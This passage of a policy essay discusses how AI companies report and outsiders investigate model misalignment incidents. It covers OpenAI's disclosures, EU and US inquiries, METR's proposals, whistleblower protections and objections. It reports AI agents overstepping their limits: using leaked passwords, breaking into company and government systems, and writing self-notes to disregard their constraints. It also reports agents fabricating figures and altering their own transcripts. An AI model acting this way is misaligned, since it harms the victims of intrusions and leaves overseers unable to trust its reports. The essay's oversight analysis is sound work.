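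OpenAI published six cases along with the procedure. During training, one model added notes to the summaries it wrote for its own later use, and some of these notes were instructions to disregard its constraints. Another model searched public code for leaked passwords to online services, used one while answering questions about company earnings, and made up the figures it still couldn't find. Most companies would not have published these cases, since nobody outside the company would otherwise have known about them.

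A company can also date an incident loosely. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the behaviour as observed in the last six months, while Fried and Sabin put the earliest case in October 2025, eleven months before publication. Both may be right if OpenAI noticed the October case much later. To judge how well the company watches its models, a reader would need to know when the incident happened and when the company discovered it.

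Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company had acted voluntarily because the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had already signed one, the EU code. But it granted OpenAI's main point, because none of the code's categories fits well when misbehaviour causes no clear security breach or measurable harm, as when OpenAI's agents filled a dormant wiki with posts.

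*"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wrote in its announcement that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". OpenAI's summary doesn't quite meet that standard, but the transcripts behind it would, at least where OpenAI could publish them without exposing private data or a method of attack.

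### Official inquiries into the 2026 break-ins

The European Commission has the broadest powers over the AI companies involved. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also lets it appoint independent experts, ask for access to a model and its source code, and fine a company for misleading answers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

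An exemption in the AI Act could end the Commission's investigation early. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the hacking tests, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The argument against this is that the victims were real companies and GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model. If the exemption applies, the EU's main AI law would not cover the largest AI incident of the year.

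In the United States, Congress has moved fastest. Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee would investigate the break-in and asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October, according to IAPP. Some of the questions concern OpenAI's own response, which METR and Redwood had no remit to examine. Senator Richard Blumenthal set a deadline of 24 September in a separate letter, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, a TechSpot article by midian182. A senator's letter has no legal force by itself, but a committee can follow it with a subpoena.

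METR's president testified at a hearing of Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September. The written evidence appears in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). Senators could question METR in public about the break-in, but METR's knowledge of it came largely from the investigation OpenAI had allowed.

State attorneys general can demand documents. Alabama's did so in August, and several others expressed interest in the break-in. Attorneys general can also sue under consumer-protection laws that are not specific to AI, as eight states did against OpenAI in October. But they look for violations of the law, so they may drop a matter that is dangerous but legal, and if they do, they rarely publish what they collected. Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, argued in an article reported by Common Dreams that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to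 establish the technical facts.

### Employees who talk

Staff can reveal the decisions that companies leave out of their postmortems, but doing so is risky. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny going beyond their jobs, and one, Mikita Balesni, says he was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". This account comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, who all favour stronger protection for whistleblowers.

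Outsiders can't tell who is right because the details are confidential. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith or take part in an investigation, but an employee has to guess whether OpenAI would count an informal talk with METR as either.

SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers inside the company, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators or journalists. If companies rely on embedded evaluators, a contract could close this gap by giving every employee the right to answer the evaluators' questions.

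Reporters and outside researchers have also found incidents that OpenAI had not announced. According to Koch, OpenAI kept quiet about at least one for weeks until outside investigators discovered it. Other reported cases involved an Australian Medicare website and sites belonging to US government agencies. Victims' logs make such discoveries possible, but a victim who sees strange traffic may not know it came from an AI company's test.

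### What METR proposed

METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on 28 July 2026 (listed in METR's *Updates*), a day before its researchers first visited OpenAI to study the break-in. In it, METR recommends that AI companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones.

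The investigators would first establish what the agents did and whether they might have done worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training, checking whether a particular run rewarded similar behaviour and whether the behaviour appeared suddenly. They would also ask whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause or only its latest result. OpenAI raised that question in its report when it disclosed that it had rewarded cheating in earlier training.

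To answer such questions, METR would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use another AI model to search the training data for similar incidents. The Decoder reports that METR would also like ablations of the training data. If investigators suspected that a model had learned to break into systems from 200 tasks that rewarded cheating, they could take a copy saved before that training, repeat the training without those tasks, and compare the two models. If the retrained model also broke into systems, the tasks would be an unlikely cause. Outsiders could design this experiment, but the company would have to run it because only the company has the saved copy and the computing power.

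METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to give the public basic facts sooner. The August report on the Hugging Face break-in was this narrower kind of investigation. OpenAI has not announced a fuller one.

METR's plan still depends on companies agreeing to it. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, employ its own experts and bring in groups such as METR. Senators introduced bills with a similar aim in September and November, proposing AI review boards.

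### A fast report and a later check

Users can get both a fast account of a failure and an independent review of it if different people provide them. The company could publish what users need to know within the first days, and outsiders could check that account once the danger has passed.

| Time after discovery | The company | The outside investigators |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Saves logs, models, prompts and code | Receive a digital fingerprint of the files |
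| First two weeks | Publishes the facts, advice to users and a list of what it doesn't know | Choose claims to test |
| First three months | Opens its records and lets staff answer questions | Publish findings, including on decisions |

The fingerprint, which programmers call a hash, is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character produces a different code, so investigators could tell whether the company had altered its logs since the first day. They could not use it to detect earlier changes, such as those OpenAI's agents made to their own transcripts, so they would still need a second record for comparison. METR has argued that systems for observing agents deserve the same protection as other critical security systems.

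The EU code already has two steps, a first notice and a final report, but the company writes both documents and sends them only to the authorities.

Outside investigators should also be able to publish an important correction as soon as they have confirmed it, much as the NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before its final report. After the Cyber Safety Review Board learned that Microsoft's crash-dump explanation was wrong, customers waited months for a correction.

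### Objections

The most obvious problem is the time that investigations take. In a May 2026 report, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and no organisation could spend months on each. A board could investigate the most severe cases and a few others chosen at random. Companies would then write every postmortem knowing that someone might check it, just as the possibility of a tax audit influences people who are never audited.

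There is money for such work. METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over the six months to August, and Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend far more. But there are probably too few people who understand the most advanced models and don't work for the companies that build them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

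Companies also have secrets worth protecting. Anthropic argues that some of its safety evidence could help malicious users or reveal commercially sensitive details of its training and computing power. Investigators could put such material in a private version and tell readers what kind of evidence is missing and whether it changes the conclusions. This works well when the missing part is a method of attack, but badly when the company removes the evidence behind the main conclusion. An official body should then see the full version.

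Giving outsiders an employee's access can also create security risks, because it adds people whom attackers could trick or bribe. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Having evaluators work only on company machines, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, reduces this risk, but it also lets the company see what they are looking at.

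The hardest objection to compulsory investigations is that plaintiffs will quote whatever a company admits, so its lawyers may tell engineers to write less down. That could leave future investigators with worse evidence. Congress partly solved this problem for transport by keeping the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. It could protect an AI board's analysis in the same way and leave the underlying documents open to victims, who would still have to prove their case from them. The board could then write frankly about decisions that lawyers would probably cut from the company's own postmortem, which would not be protected.
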